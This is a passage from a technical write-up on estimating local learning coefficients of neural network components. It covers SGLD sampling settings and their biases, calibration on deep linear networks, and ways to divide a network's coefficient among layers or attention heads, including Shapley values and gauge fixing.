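The loss (a + b)² fails the test because its edge has a double root. Its diagonal crossing at (1, 1) would give a value of 1. The algorithm then replaces b with b − a, which turns the loss into b² and moves the crossing to (2, 2), giving the correct value of 1/2. Earlier versions of this method could go on changing variables forever, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a limit on the number of changes needed. They also note that the algorithm computes Wang and colleagues' restricted value exactly when all but two weights are frozen and the loss has a suitable polynomial form.

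One of their examples shows that a gap need not be a multiple of 1/2. The network has L layers, squares its activations between them, and uses the same matrix in every layer, with top row (θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁²) and bottom row (θ₁², θ₂²). The target is 0 and both parameters are at 0. For one layer, the algorithm gives 3/4 for the whole network. Freezing either parameter leaves a loss that grows as the square of the other, so the restricted values are 1/2 each and the gap is 1/4. For five layers, the algorithm gives 3/124. The loss grows as the 62nd power of either parameter when the other is frozen, so the restricted values sum to 4/124 and the gap is 1/124.

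### Signs of a singular minimum

A silent unit can be a warning sign, depending on why it is silent. A ReLU neuron that is inactive on all the data adds nothing to the gap, and Aoyagi shows that removing it does not change the coefficient. A unit is a warning sign if its incoming and outgoing weights are both zero. If only the outgoing weights are zero, the case resembles the loss (ab)² at a point on one axis away from the origin, where the gap is zero.

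*From Global to Local* lists several other local degeneracies, including neurons with identical incoming weights and ReLU neurons that are active on every input. A layer of always-active neurons behaves like a linear layer, so the rank calculations for linear networks apply to it.

Unused rank is the second sign. For two matrices that multiply each other, some hidden dimensions are idle if h − r₁ − r₂ + r is positive. The minimum is then singular unless W₁ has rank n or W₂ has rank m, in which case the idle block has no inputs or no outputs.

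An attention head that has not learned anything can show how large the effect is. Take a head of size 32 in a model of width 256, and suppose that its value and output matrices are both zero. Suppose also that the vectors it averages span all 256 dimensions over the data. Each of the head's four matrices has restricted value 0: the value and output matrices silence each other, and changes in the queries and keys never reach the output. For the head as a whole, the loss depends on the product W_O W_V. If W_V has rank k, keeping this product at zero imposes

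(32 − k)(256 − k) + 256k

conditions. The minimum is 7,936, at k = 16, so the head's value is 3,968 and the gap between its four matrices is −3,968. In the full-rank head of the same size, without rotary encoding, the gap was 1,024. Adding up the values of the four matrices would therefore make the unused head look as if it had no complexity at all.

In practice, factors are more often small than exactly zero, so the tolerance matters. Suppose the loss is (ab)², training ends at a = 0.05 and b = 0, and both weights can range from −1 to 1. The exact restricted value of b is 1/2, because the loss with a frozen is 0.0025b². But this loss never exceeds 0.0025, so at a tolerance of 0.01, b can take any value in its range and its slope λ(ε) is 0. The slope for a is also 0. For both weights together, Levine's area formula gives a slope of about 0.35 at this tolerance, so the measured gap is about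 −0.35, although the exact gap is zero. At a tolerance of 0.0001, b has to stay within 0.2 of zero, and its slope is 1/2 again.

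## Estimating both sides of the comparison by sampling

Nobody can compute either side of the gap exactly for a large nonlinear network. Researchers instead sample weights near the trained ones and see how much the loss rises on average. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L(w)] − L(w*) ).

Here L is the average loss on n training examples, and E is an average over weights w drawn from the density proportional to

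exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

The first term favours weights with low loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. The second is a penalty, scaled by the localisation strength γ, that keeps the samples near w*.

The estimator follows from the integral Z that gave the addition rule. Write t for nβ and leave out the penalty. The average excess loss under the density proportional to exp(−tK) is −d log Z(t)/dt. Since Z(t) behaves like a constant times t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1), this average is about

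λ/t − (m − 1)/(t log t).

Multiplying by t gives λ minus about (m − 1)/log t, where m is the multiplicity. Watanabe proved that the estimator is asymptotically unbiased if β = 1/log n. With a million examples, t = nβ is then about 72,000, so a multiplicity of 2 lowers the estimate by roughly 0.09.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at w* and repeatedly adds

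Δw = −(s/2) [ nβ g + γ(w − w*) ] + √s η,

where s is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples, and η is fresh standard normal noise for every weight. The early steps, known as the burn-in, do not count towards the average.

For a restricted value, the same steps apply only to the weights in the chosen component. The penalty also involves only those weights, but the loss is still that of the whole network. A partition into k components takes k + 1 runs, one for each component and one for the whole network. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor for a single estimate on the largest Pythia model they measured. If restricted runs took as long, a hundred components would take about two weeks on the same processor.

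### The quadratic case

When the loss is quadratic near w*, the estimate has a closed form. Let H be the Hessian and δ = w − w*. The excess loss is ½δᵀHδ, so the sampled density is Gaussian with covariance (nβH + γI)⁻¹. The average of ½δᵀHδ is half the trace of H times this covariance, and hence

λ̂ = ½ tr[ nβH (nβH + γI)⁻¹ ] = ½ Σ xᵢ/(xᵢ + γ), with xᵢ = nβhᵢ,

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. Freezing the weights outside component C sets their entries of δ to zero, so the restricted estimate is the same expression with the diagonal block H_CC in place of H.

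A direction whose curvature is far above γ/(nβ) contributes nearly 1/2 to the estimate, as it does to the exact value. A direction with curvature γ/(nβ) contributes 1/4, and one with far lower curvature contributes almost nothing. Without the factor of 1/2, the sum is what David MacKay called the effective number of parameters of a Bayesian model, meaning the number that the data, rather than the prior, determine. Here the penalty takes the place of the prior.

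Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for the Pythia models. At these settings, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to contribute 1/4 to the estimate, and one with curvature 0.1 contributes only 0.005. This may partly explain why their estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. They list this mismatch among the method's unsolved problems.

### Settings to hold equal

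When the excess loss is a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v), the estimates for the components add up to the estimate for the whole, because the penalty is a sum too. This holds at every nβ and γ, not only in the limit, but only if both sides use the same settings.

The localisation strength, γ, is the easiest setting to get wrong. For the loss ½(a² + b²) with nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.495 for each weight and 0.990 for the whole. If the single-weight runs used γ = 100 instead, each would give 0.25, and the gap would appear to be −0.49 even though the weights do not interact. Chun set γ to 2 divided by the number of weights, to keep the penalty comparable across layers of different sizes. Applying this rule separately to a network and its components would give every component a larger γ than the network and make the sum too low. Some papers also write the penalty without the factor of 1/2, so copying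 their γ may halve the penalty.

The number of examples, n, and β enter the density as the product nβ. A larger nβ confines the samples to lower losses and makes weaker curvatures affect the estimate, so a side with a larger nβ tends to get a higher estimate. In principle β should cancel out, but Urdshals and colleagues found their estimates sensitive to it and judged β = 1/log n too small for stable results. They therefore compared checkpoints of the same model at fixed settings, hypothesizing that any bias would affect all checkpoints alike. That hypothesis is harder to defend for a gap, because sampling one component is a different problem from sampling the whole network, even at identical settings.

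Both sides also need the same training examples. Whether two components share a direction can depend on the data, as the example with two equal inputs showed, so changing the training examples can change the quantity being estimated.

A preconditioner gives each weight its own step size. If these step sizes are fixed, they change how fast the sampler explores but not the density it samples. Adaptive preconditioners recalculate the step sizes from recent gradients as the sampler moves, which can distort the density. Using an adaptive preconditioner on only one side of the comparison would add this distortion to the estimated gap between the two sides.

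The overall step size s, by contrast, is not part of the target density, and the two sides may need different values. In the quadratic case, SGLD inflates the variance along a direction by a factor of 1/(1 − s(x + γ)/4). The whole network's largest curvature is at least as large as any component's, so its run needs steps at least as short. For example, in the loss (w₁w₂⋯w₁₀ − 1)² with every weight at 1, each weight alone has curvature 2, but the direction that raises all ten equally has curvature 20. Ignoring the penalty, a step size that makes the restricted estimates 8 per cent too high makes the whole-model estimate four times its correct value.

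The last setting is the baseline, L(w*), which every run subtracts. If the baseline is too high by e, each estimate is too low by nβe. The sum over k components contains this error k times and the whole-model estimate contains it once, so the gap is too low by (k − 1)nβe. With 17 components, nβ = 30 and a baseline that is 0.01 too high, the error in the gap is 4.8. Evaluating the trained network on the same batches as the sampled weights removes much of the noise that causes such errors.

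### Nearly shared directions

With equal settings and a quadratic loss, the estimated gap is never negative. To prove this, take the eigenvectors uⱼ of all the diagonal blocks, with zeros filled in for the weights outside each block. Together they form an orthonormal basis. Let vᵢ be the eigenvectors of H, and let cᵢⱼ be the squared dot product of vᵢ and uⱼ. The block eigenvalue belonging to uⱼ is

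μⱼ = uⱼᵀHuⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼhᵢ.

For each j the numbers cᵢⱼ sum to 1, so μⱼ is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of H. The function f(x) = x/(x + γ) is concave, which means that its value at an average is at least the average of its values. Hence

Σⱼ f(nβμⱼ) ≥ Σⱼ Σᵢ cᵢⱼ f(nβhᵢ) = Σᵢ f(nβhᵢ).

The last step holds because the cᵢⱼ also sum to 1 over j. Half the left side is the sum of the restricted estimates, and half the right side is the whole-model estimate.

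Equality requires every uⱼ to be an eigenvector of H, which happens only when every entry of H linking different components is zero. So any interaction between components makes the estimated gap positive, even if it leaves the exact gap at zero.

The difference can be large. Let two weights have the Hessian

H = [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]],

with eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and treat each weight as a component. For ρ = 0.999 both eigenvalues are positive, so the exact gap is 0. At nβ/γ = 100, each restricted estimate is ½ × 100/101 = 0.495, for a sum of 0.990. The whole-model estimate is

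½ (199.9/200.9 + 0.1/1.1) = 0.543.

The estimated gap is therefore 0.447, nearly the 1/2 that an exactly shared direction (ρ = 1) would give. The table compares the two cases.

| nβ/γ | Sum of restricted estimates | Whole, ρ = 0.999 | Gap, ρ = 0.999 | Gap, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.334 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.481 | 0.428 | 0.433 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.543 | 0.447 | 0.493 |
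| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.750 | 0.249 | 0.499 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.045 | 0.500 |

At any one of the first three settings, the two cases are hard to tell apart. Across all five, one gap levels off at 1/2, while the other rises and then falls towards zero. An estimated gap should therefore come with a sweep over several orders of magnitude of γ at fixed nβ. In a large network, the gap may never level off. If the Hessian's spectrum has no clear break, as in Wang and colleagues' language model, some directions are likely to change status at every γ. In that case, it's better to report the gap as a function of γ than at a single value of γ.

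Chun's experiments show the same effect of weak curvature within a single layer. Chun added a bump to the flat sheet of inputs, which should raise the layer's exact value by 2, however small the bump is. A wide bump of height 1 raised the estimate by 1.32, while a narrow bump of the same height, which few inputs reached, raised it by only 0.10.

Lowering γ creates two problems. The samples spread about 1/√γ along a free direction, which is a distance of 10 when γ = 0.01. In the network with output abx, trained to a = b = 1, this is far outside the neighbourhood where the quadratic formula applies. The sampler also takes longer to explore weakly curved directions. With ρ = 0.999, nβ = 100, γ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.0002, the restricted runs settle within a few hundred steps, but after 10,000 steps the whole-network run has reached only a fifth of its final variance along the weak direction.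 Its estimate is then about 0.60 instead of 0.955, and the gap is about 0.4 instead of 0.045. If every chain in a sweep has the same length, nearly shared directions can look exactly shared even at low γ.

Rescaling the weights can change the estimated gap, although it leaves the exact gap unchanged. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude and found that the whole-model estimate stayed the same as long as the preconditioner matched the rescaling. Restricted estimates can change, however. In the network with output abx, the estimated gap is 0.496 when a = b = 1 and nβ/γ = 100. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the loss has a curvature of only 0.02 in a, so the restricted estimate for a falls to 0.333. The estimates for b and for the whole stay close to 1/2, so the gap also falls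 to 0.333. This effect comes from the penalty, so a preconditioner with fixed step sizes doesn't remove it.

The proof covers only quadratic losses. For (ab)² at the origin, both restricted estimates are exactly 0 and the whole-model estimate is positive, so the estimated gap is negative, like the exact gap. An estimated gap that is negative by more than the sampling error therefore suggests either a singular minimum or a fault in the sampling.

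### Samplers tested against known values

Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses the gradient on all the data and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. They ran both on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, using data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two methods gave almost identical estimates at every size, and SGLD was much faster on large data sets. The agreement rules out a large error from small batches in that network, but not an error common to both methods.

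SGLD is not guaranteed in general to sample the right density. *From Global to Local* points out that the usual convergence theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. The loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N, which meets this condition only for N = 1. With all but one layer frozen, the loss is quadratic, so every restricted run meets the condition, but for N > 1 the whole-network run does not.

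The paper therefore tests samplers on deep linear networks, whose exact values are known. The samplers are SGLD, two versions of it with adaptive step sizes (based on the optimisers RMSProp and Adam), and two with momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). Each run takes 50,000 steps and discards the first 90 per cent, with n set to a million, γ to 1 and β to 1/log n. The largest networks have up to 40 layers.

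Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between networks, and more often ranked networks in the correct order. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million, and less clear at 100,000.

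These tests used the most degenerate minima, where the coefficient is lowest. On much smaller networks, *From Global to Local* also compared estimates at these minima with estimates at arbitrary minima, which are usually less degenerate. SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions systematically overestimated it at the less degenerate minima, but only mildly, if at all, at the most degenerate ones. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall at this size. Estimates from all five samplers varied more at the most degenerate minima. The paper does not explain why the adaptive samplers have different biases.

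All these runs sampled whole networks, so they do not directly measure the bias in a gap. A component usually has fewer degenerate directions than the network around it. If its estimates behave like those at less degenerate minima, SGLD would estimate the components about correctly and underestimate the whole, while the adaptive samplers would overestimate the components by a larger proportion than the whole. Either bias would make the gap look too large.

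Estimation errors matter more when the gap between the two sides is small. For ten invertible linear layers of equal width, the sum is ten times the whole-model value, so errors of 5 per cent would hardly change the conclusion. In the network with widths 10, 3, 10, the sum is 30 and the whole-model value is 25.5, so errors of 5 per cent in opposite directions would change the gap of 4.5 by about 2.8.

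*From Global to Local* also tests restricted estimates on attention heads in a four-layer, attention-only language model. It compares SGLD with the RMSProp version at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003, and shows curves over training for one head. The RMSProp curves were more consistent across step sizes, and the loss had fewer sudden spikes during sampling. When the steps were too large, the RMSProp version returned invalid numbers, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. The head's exact value is unknown, so the experiment can show how consistent the estimates are but not how accurate. It also does not compare the sum of the heads' estimates with the estimate for the whole model.

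Estimates can fail even for a single linear layer. Chun measured how much LayerNorm lowers the local learning coefficient of a layer with 12 inputs and 10 outputs. The predicted drop was 5.0, but the median over five runs was 3.68, with a standard deviation of 2.07. Some runs clustered near 3 and others between 7 and 8. The exact coefficients are 60 and 55, so the median's error of 1.3 is only about 2 per cent of either but a quarter of their difference. The gap between a network's coefficient and the sum of its components' coefficients is also a difference between large estimates, and it involves more of them.

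Chun avoided networks with several layers, expecting the exchanges between adjacent matrices to overwhelm the sampler and make clean estimates intractable. A test of the gap has to include these exchanges, since they are a main source of shared directions. Results for deep linear networks are more encouraging, because well-tuned samplers estimated their whole-model values accurately on average despite many such exchanges. But that tuning relied on knowing the true values, which are not known for a nonlinear network.

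### Calibrating the comparison

One way to get known answers is to run the complete comparison first on a linear network that has a known gap and about as many layers and weights as the real network. *From Global to Local* describes how to generate suitable minima. The method starts with matrices of zeros and ones that have at most one 1 in each row and column, so the ranks are easy to read off. It then uses random invertible matrices to change the coordinates between the layers. This makes the weights more realistic but preserves the ranks, and therefore the exact restricted and whole-model values.

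The next step is to estimate the local learning coefficient of every layer and of the whole network, using the settings planned for the real comparison and several random seeds. At a smooth minimum of a small network, one can also calculate the Hessian and put it into the trace formula. The difference between the exact value and the formula's value is the effect of γ. Any difference between the formula's value and the sampled value is due to the sampler or to the loss not being quadratic. Longer chains or shorter steps can reduce the sampler's error but not the effect of γ.

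Suppose that the network with widths 10, 3, 10 gives estimates of 14.6 and 14.7 for the layers and 24.3 for the whole. The layer estimates sum to 29.3, which is 97.7 per cent of the exact value, while the whole-model estimate is 95.3 per cent of its exact value. Suppose also that the real network gives a sum of 310 and a whole-model estimate of 290, an apparent gap of 20. Dividing the sum and the whole-model estimate by their respective percentages gives 317.4 and 304.3, which reduces the gap to 13.1. If whole-model estimates vary by 2 per cent between seeds, that adds an uncertainty of about 6. The corrected gap would still be positive, but only about twice that uncertainty.

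The correction assumes that the real network has the same relative errors as the linear one. This may not be true, because linear networks are only mildly singular. Calibrating on several minima is safer, especially if they include a singular one with a negative gap, such as the 2, 2, 2 network with target 0 and both matrices zero. If the errors differ between minima, the uncertainty in the real network's gap should include their spread.

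### Signs that the sampling has failed

A negative estimate is always wrong, because exact coefficients cannot be negative. It means the sampled weights had a lower average loss than the baseline, so either the baseline is inaccurate or the trained weights are not at a minimum. In the second case, the component estimates may still be positive. At the saddle point of a² + b² − 4ab, for example, the loss rises when a or b changes alone, but the whole-network sampler can lower it by changing both together.

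A whole-model estimate can be too low for this reason without becoming negative. In the quadratic formula, a direction with x = −γ/2 contributes −1/2, which cancels the contribution of one strongly curved direction. A thousand such directions would lower the estimate by 500. If they all involved several components, the restricted estimates could remain normal, and the measured gap would be 500 too large. So it's worth training the network until its loss settles before measuring a gap.

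The loss trace, which records the loss during sampling, is another check. Furman and Lau recommend sampling until the trace is flat and discarding all earlier samples, because even a slow upward drift can mean the estimate is much too low. The traces of the components and the whole network need separate checks, since the whole network often takes longer to settle.

Several chains started from the same weights should also agree. Chun's results for ten outputs fell into two groups, which the median alone would not have shown. If chains disagree, it is better to inspect each trace and rerun with longer chains or smaller steps than to average the results. An estimate far above half the number of sampled weights is also a warning sign, because the exact value cannot exceed that limit. *From Global to Local* found that the RMSProp version overshot it by orders of magnitude when its steps were too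 large.

Furman and Lau choose the step size using the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted algorithm. They calculate it on a fraction of the steps, for example one in twenty, without rejecting any, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average indicates numerical errors, so the steps should be shorter, while a higher one means they can be longer. (Their text mistakenly swaps these two adjustments.) They also advise tuning each model size separately, since larger models usually need shorter steps and so more of them. The same advice applies to a component and the network that contains it.

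## Dividing the whole-model value among components

Dividing the whole-model value among components requires a rule for handling the gap, and several possible rules disagree even when every coefficient is known exactly. A linear network with widths 20, 3 and 10 provides an example. Its matrices W₁, with 60 weights, and W₂, with 30, both have rank 3, and the inputs span all 20 dimensions. The product W₂W₁ is a 10 × 20 matrix of rank 3. Such matrices form a surface of 200 − 7 × 17 = 81 dimensions, so the whole-model value is half that, 40.5. With one matrix frozen, every change in the other alters the outputs, so the restricted values are 30 and 15, which sum to 45. The gap of 4.5 arises because an invertible 3 × 3 matrix C can be moved between the two layers without changing their product.

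One alternative is to start from the whole network and see how much its value falls when a component is frozen. This is the component's marginal value:

marginal value of C₁ = λ(w*) − (the value with C₁ frozen and all other weights free).

The marginal value is 40.5 − 15 = 25.5 for W₁ and 40.5 − 30 = 10.5 for W₂. These sum to 36, which is 4.5 less than the whole-model value. With two components, the sum of the marginal values always falls short of the whole-model value by as much as the sum of the restricted values exceeds it.

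In this network, W₁ selects the three-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional input space to which the network responds, which takes 3 × 17 = 51 numbers to specify. W₂ selects the three-dimensional subspace of outputs that the network can produce, which takes 3 × 7 = 21 numbers. The other nine of the 81 numbers describe how the first subspace maps onto the second. W₁'s marginal value is half of 51, W₂'s is half of 21, and the missing 4.5 is half of nine. Either matrix can supply these nine numbers, so there is no particular reason to assign them to one matrix rather than the other.

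The simplest accurate breakdown is therefore 25.5 for W₁, 10.5 for W₂ and 4.5 shared. With more than two components, "shared" could mean either the gap or the part of the whole-model value left after subtracting the marginal values, and the two can differ. In the three-weight network with loss (abc − 1)², for instance, the gap is 1, but the remainder is the entire whole-model value of 1/2 because every marginal value is 0. Anyone reporting a shared amount should specify which one they mean.

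### Slices and projections

The marginal value also has a geometric meaning. Split the weights into u and v, and consider the region where the excess loss is below ε. Its volume is the sum, over all u, of the volume of the slice of v that gives low loss with that u. The settings of u that have any such v form the projection of the region onto u. If most slices over the projection are about as large as the slice at the trained u*, the region's volume is roughly the volume of the projection times the volume of that one slice. Multiplying volumes adds their exponents:

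whole-model value = exponent of the projection onto u + restricted value of v.

The marginal value of u is the exponent of the projection, which consists of the settings of u for which some nearby v brings the excess loss below ε. Halving the excess loss takes 30 more bits to specify W₁ if W₂ has to stay as trained, and 25.5 more if W₂ can be readjusted to suit the new W₁.

The split resembles the chain rule for entropy, which says that the joint entropy of two variables is the entropy of the first plus the conditional entropy of the second given the first. Suppose we draw (u, v) uniformly from the low-loss region. The joint entropy is then the logarithm of the region's volume, the projection corresponds to the entropy of u, and the slice corresponds to the conditional entropy of v given u. The gap is the rate at which the mutual information between u and v grows as the tolerance shrinks.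 In the example, the information that W₁ provides about W₂ increases by 4.5 bits each time the tolerance is halved.

The assumption about the slices holds for every quadratic loss, because the low-loss region is then convex and symmetric about the trained weights. *A low-technology estimate in convex geometry* gives a one-line proof of the main step. At a fraction t of the way from the centre of the projection to its edge, the slice contains a copy of the central slice shrunk by the factor 1 − t. Halfway out, the slice's volume is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the central slice's, whatever the value of ε. *Rogers-Shephard and local Loomis-Whitney type inequalities* (2017) discusses the general bounds for convex bodies, the harder of which Rogers and Shephard proved in 1958. The constants in these bounds depend on the number of dimensions, but they do not affect the exponent.

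For a quadratic loss, we can also read the marginal value off the Hessian. If v always adjusts to keep the loss as low as possible, the curvature that remains in u is

H_uu − H_uv H_vv⁻¹ H_vu,

and the marginal value is half the rank of this matrix. (If H_vv has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) For the network with output abx at a = b = 1, this is 2 − 2 × ½ × 2 = 0, since b can undo any small change in a.

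At a curved but smooth minimum, it is enough that J and the columns of J belonging to v keep constant rank at all nearby settings, including those with u away from u*. The half-rank formula requires less, and the difference can matter. Suppose the output is a + bc, the target is 0 and all three weights are 0. The whole-model value is 1/2. With a and b frozen at 0, c has no effect, so its restricted value is 0 and the marginal value of {a, b} is 1/2. But whenever |a| is at most |b|, some c between −1 and 1 brings the loss to zero, so the projection onto a and b has exponent 0. At a = b = 0, every c in that interval keeps the loss within ε, whereas at a = 0 and b = 0.1 the values of c that do so span a length of only 20√ε. The marginal value of {a, b} still measures how much the whole-model value falls when a and b are frozen, but not what happens if c can readjust.

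### Adding components in order

Some rules make the parts sum to the whole by construction. Let λ(S) be the local learning coefficient when the components in a set S are free and all others are frozen, with λ = 0 for the empty set. We can unfreeze the components one at a time and assign each the amount by which it raises λ(S). If W₁ comes first, it gets 30 and W₂ gets 10.5. If W₂ comes first, it gets 15 and W₁ gets 25.5. The total is 40.5 in both cases. An engineer who plans to unfreeze layers in a known sequence has a reason to prefer that order, but in most cases there is no reason to prefer one order over another.

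The Shapley value averages the charges over all orders. It gives W₁ the average of 30 and 25.5, which is 27.75, and W₂ the average of 15 and 10.5, which is 12.75. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it for dividing what a group of players earns together. As *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) explains, four axioms single it out. For learning coefficients they amount to the following:

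- The charges sum to the whole-model value.
- Two components get the same charge if they always add the same amount to any set that contains neither.
- A component that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the value of every set is the sum of two separate terms, so is every charge.

The last axiom applies naturally to a network made of two subnetworks that do not interact, where each layer has weights in both. The network's coefficient is the sum of the subnetworks' coefficients, so a layer's share of the total should be the sum of its shares in the two subnetworks.

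The second axiom is easier to dispute here. It divides the shared 4.5 equally between W₁ and W₂, although W₁ has twice as many weights. Dividing the 4.5 in proportion to the number of weights would give W₁ 28.5 and W₂ 12, which also sum to 40.5.

Statisticians use the Shapley value to divide a regression's R², the fraction of variation it explains, among its inputs. The problem is similar because correlated inputs can explain the same variation. No published work appears to have applied this method to learning coefficients, so the Shapley values here are not an established measure.

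The nearest published use of Shapley values is in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which divides a change over time in one component's curvature, not the whole network's coefficient at one time. Ji and colleagues measured the Fisher trace of single components in Pythia-1B, which adds up the loss's curvatures in a component's weights instead of counting the curved directions. To explain why the trace changed between two checkpoints, they divided the network's weights into the component's own weights, those of earlier layers, and the rest, which are mostly those of later layers. They then built the eight hybrid networks that take each group from one checkpoint or the other. Swapping one group at a time left a residual equal to 38 per cent of the attributed change, whereas Shapley values accounted for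 the change exactly. Where the trace changed by more than 5 per cent, the component's own weights accounted for only 21 per cent of the attributed change, the earlier layers for 35 per cent and the rest for 44 per cent.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of components grows. With k components there are 2^k − 1 nonempty sets to measure, which is 131,071 for sixteen attention heads plus one component for all other weights. Averaging over a random sample of 100 orderings of the components would require measuring at most 1,601 sets. At 3.5 hours per set, the time Urdshals and colleagues needed for the largest Pythia model they measured, this would take nearly eight months on one processor.

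### Why no group pays more than its own value

At a smooth minimum, the charges have a useful bound. Suppose the half-rank formula holds for every set of components, so that λ(S) is half the rank of the columns of J that belong to S. A new component raises the rank only by the output changes that the components in S cannot already produce. The more components S contains, the less there is left to add. This property is called submodularity:

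λ(S ∪ T) + λ(S ∩ T) ≤ λ(S) + λ(T) for all sets S and T.

Strass (2026), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the reverse case, in which a player adds more to a larger group. These games are called convex, and Shapley proved in 1971 that they have a nonempty core, meaning that the winnings can be divided so that no group would earn more by itself. Learning coefficients behave like costs instead of winnings, which reverses the inequalities. The theorem then guarantees a division in which no group of components is assigned more than λ(S), the restricted value of the group taken together.

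Freeing the components one at a time, in any order, and assigning each the amount it adds to λ gives such a division. When a member of a group S is freed, components outside S may already be free. By submodularity, the member then adds no more than it would if only the earlier members of S were free. The amounts added with only members of S free sum to exactly λ(S), so the members' shares sum to at most λ(S). The Shapley value averages these shares over all orders, so it obeys the same bound.

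It follows that each component's share lies between its marginal value and its restricted value. For W₁ this range is narrow, from 25.5 to 30. In the stack of ten invertible layers of width 100, where λ(S) is 5,000 for every nonempty set, the range is as wide as it can be, from a marginal value of 0 to a restricted value of 5,000. In any order, the first layer is assigned 5,000 and the other nine are assigned 0, so each layer's Shapley value is 500.

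### Removing the freedom first

Another approach is to eliminate the shared directions before measuring, by choosing three rows of W₂ that form an invertible 3 × 3 block and holding that block at its trained value. This rules out any exchange, because every C other than the identity would change the block. The network can still represent every nearby function, so its value remains 40.5. W₂ now has 21 free weights and a restricted value of 10.5, while the restricted value of W₁ is still 30. These sum to 40.5, so the gap is zero. Holding a 3 × 3 block of W₁ instead gives 25.5 for W₁ and 15 for W₂. These two divisions are the same as those from the two orders.

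Intermediate divisions are also possible. Suppose the chosen blocks of W₁ and W₂ both equal the identity matrix. We can hold fixed j entries of the W₁ block and the entries at the other 9 − j positions of the W₂ block. This again leaves no exchange, and W₁ gets 30 − j/2. There are ten such divisions, from 30 + 10.5 to 25.5 + 15 in steps of 1/2, and the Shapley value falls midway between two of them. The function, loss and whole-model value are the same for all ten. Only the choice of which nine weights to hold fixed differs, so the division of the shared 4.5 is a convention.

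Physicists call this kind of choice fixing a gauge. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example for networks with one hidden layer. It scales each neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and absorbs the factor into the neuron's outgoing weight. With layers as components, this lowers the first layer's value by 1/2 per neuron and leaves the second layer's unchanged. The scaling works only where no neuron's incoming weights are all zero, just as the 3 × 3 block has to stay invertible. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same kind of freedom to turn square blocks of synchronised neurons' incoming weights into identity matrices, so that fewer pairs of variables interact and the network may be easier to interpret.

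*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends separating quantities that depend on such choices from quantities that do not. The exact restricted, marginal and Shapley values of the two layers do not depend on C, because replacing W₁ by CW₁ and W₂ by W₂C⁻¹ changes the coordinates within each layer without mixing the layers, so every λ(S) stays the same. However, the division obtained by holding one block fixed depends on which block we hold.

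Fixing weights is most useful when a shared direction involves nearly every component. In a transformer of width 256 without normalisation, a change of coordinates in the residual stream contributes 32,768 to the gap. Fixing 256 linearly independent token vectors in the embedding removes this contribution. If the embedding has no degenerate directions of its own, its restricted value falls by 32,768 and every attention head keeps its value. We could equally subtract this amount from the final matrix's value instead. Merging W₁ and W₂ gives only their total of 40.5. Merging is a better choice for the four matrices of an attention head if the question is how complex the head is as a unit.

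The table compares the rules for the 20, 3, 10 network, with the number of sampling runs each needs for k components.

| Rule | Question | W₁ | W₂ | Sum | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted value | How precisely must the component be set if the rest stays as trained? | 30 | 15 | 45 | k |
| Marginal value | How much does the whole lose if the component is frozen? | 25.5 | 10.5 | 36 | k + 1 |
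| One at a time, W₁ first | What does each component add in this order? | 30 | 10.5 | 40.5 | k |
| Shapley value | What does each component add on average over all orders? | 27.75 | 12.75 | 40.5 | 2^k − 1 |
| Merging | How complex are the components as one unit? | – | – | 40.5 | one per unit |
| Holding a block of W₁ | What is left for each component once these weights are held? | 25.5 | 15 | 40.5 | k |
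| Shared amount listed separately | What does each component add last, and what remains? | 25.5 | 10.5 | 36 + 4.5 | k + 1 |

Holding a block fixed requires knowing the shared directions in advance. An extra run for the whole network can show whether any shared directions remain. The rules that subtract one estimate from another are more sensitive to sampling error than the restricted values are.

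### Singular minima reverse the bounds

For the loss (ab)² at the origin, both restricted values are 0 and the whole-model value is 1/2, so each marginal value is 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. The marginal values sum to 1 and the restricted values sum to 0, so the marginal sum is the larger one, the reverse of what happens at a smooth minimum. Whichever weight is added first adds 0, and the second adds 1/2, so the Shapley value of each weight is 1/4. This exceeds the weight's restricted value of 0, which breaks the bound that a component's share is at most its restricted value. Listing the shared amount separately would give 1/2 for each weight and −1/2 for the shared amount.

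The rule for slices and projections fails here because the central slice is unusually wide. At a = 0, b can take any value from −1 to 1, but at a = 0.5, with a tolerance of one millionth, b must be within 0.002 of zero. The projection onto a is also the full interval, so the projection and the central slice both have exponent 0, but the region has exponent 1/2.

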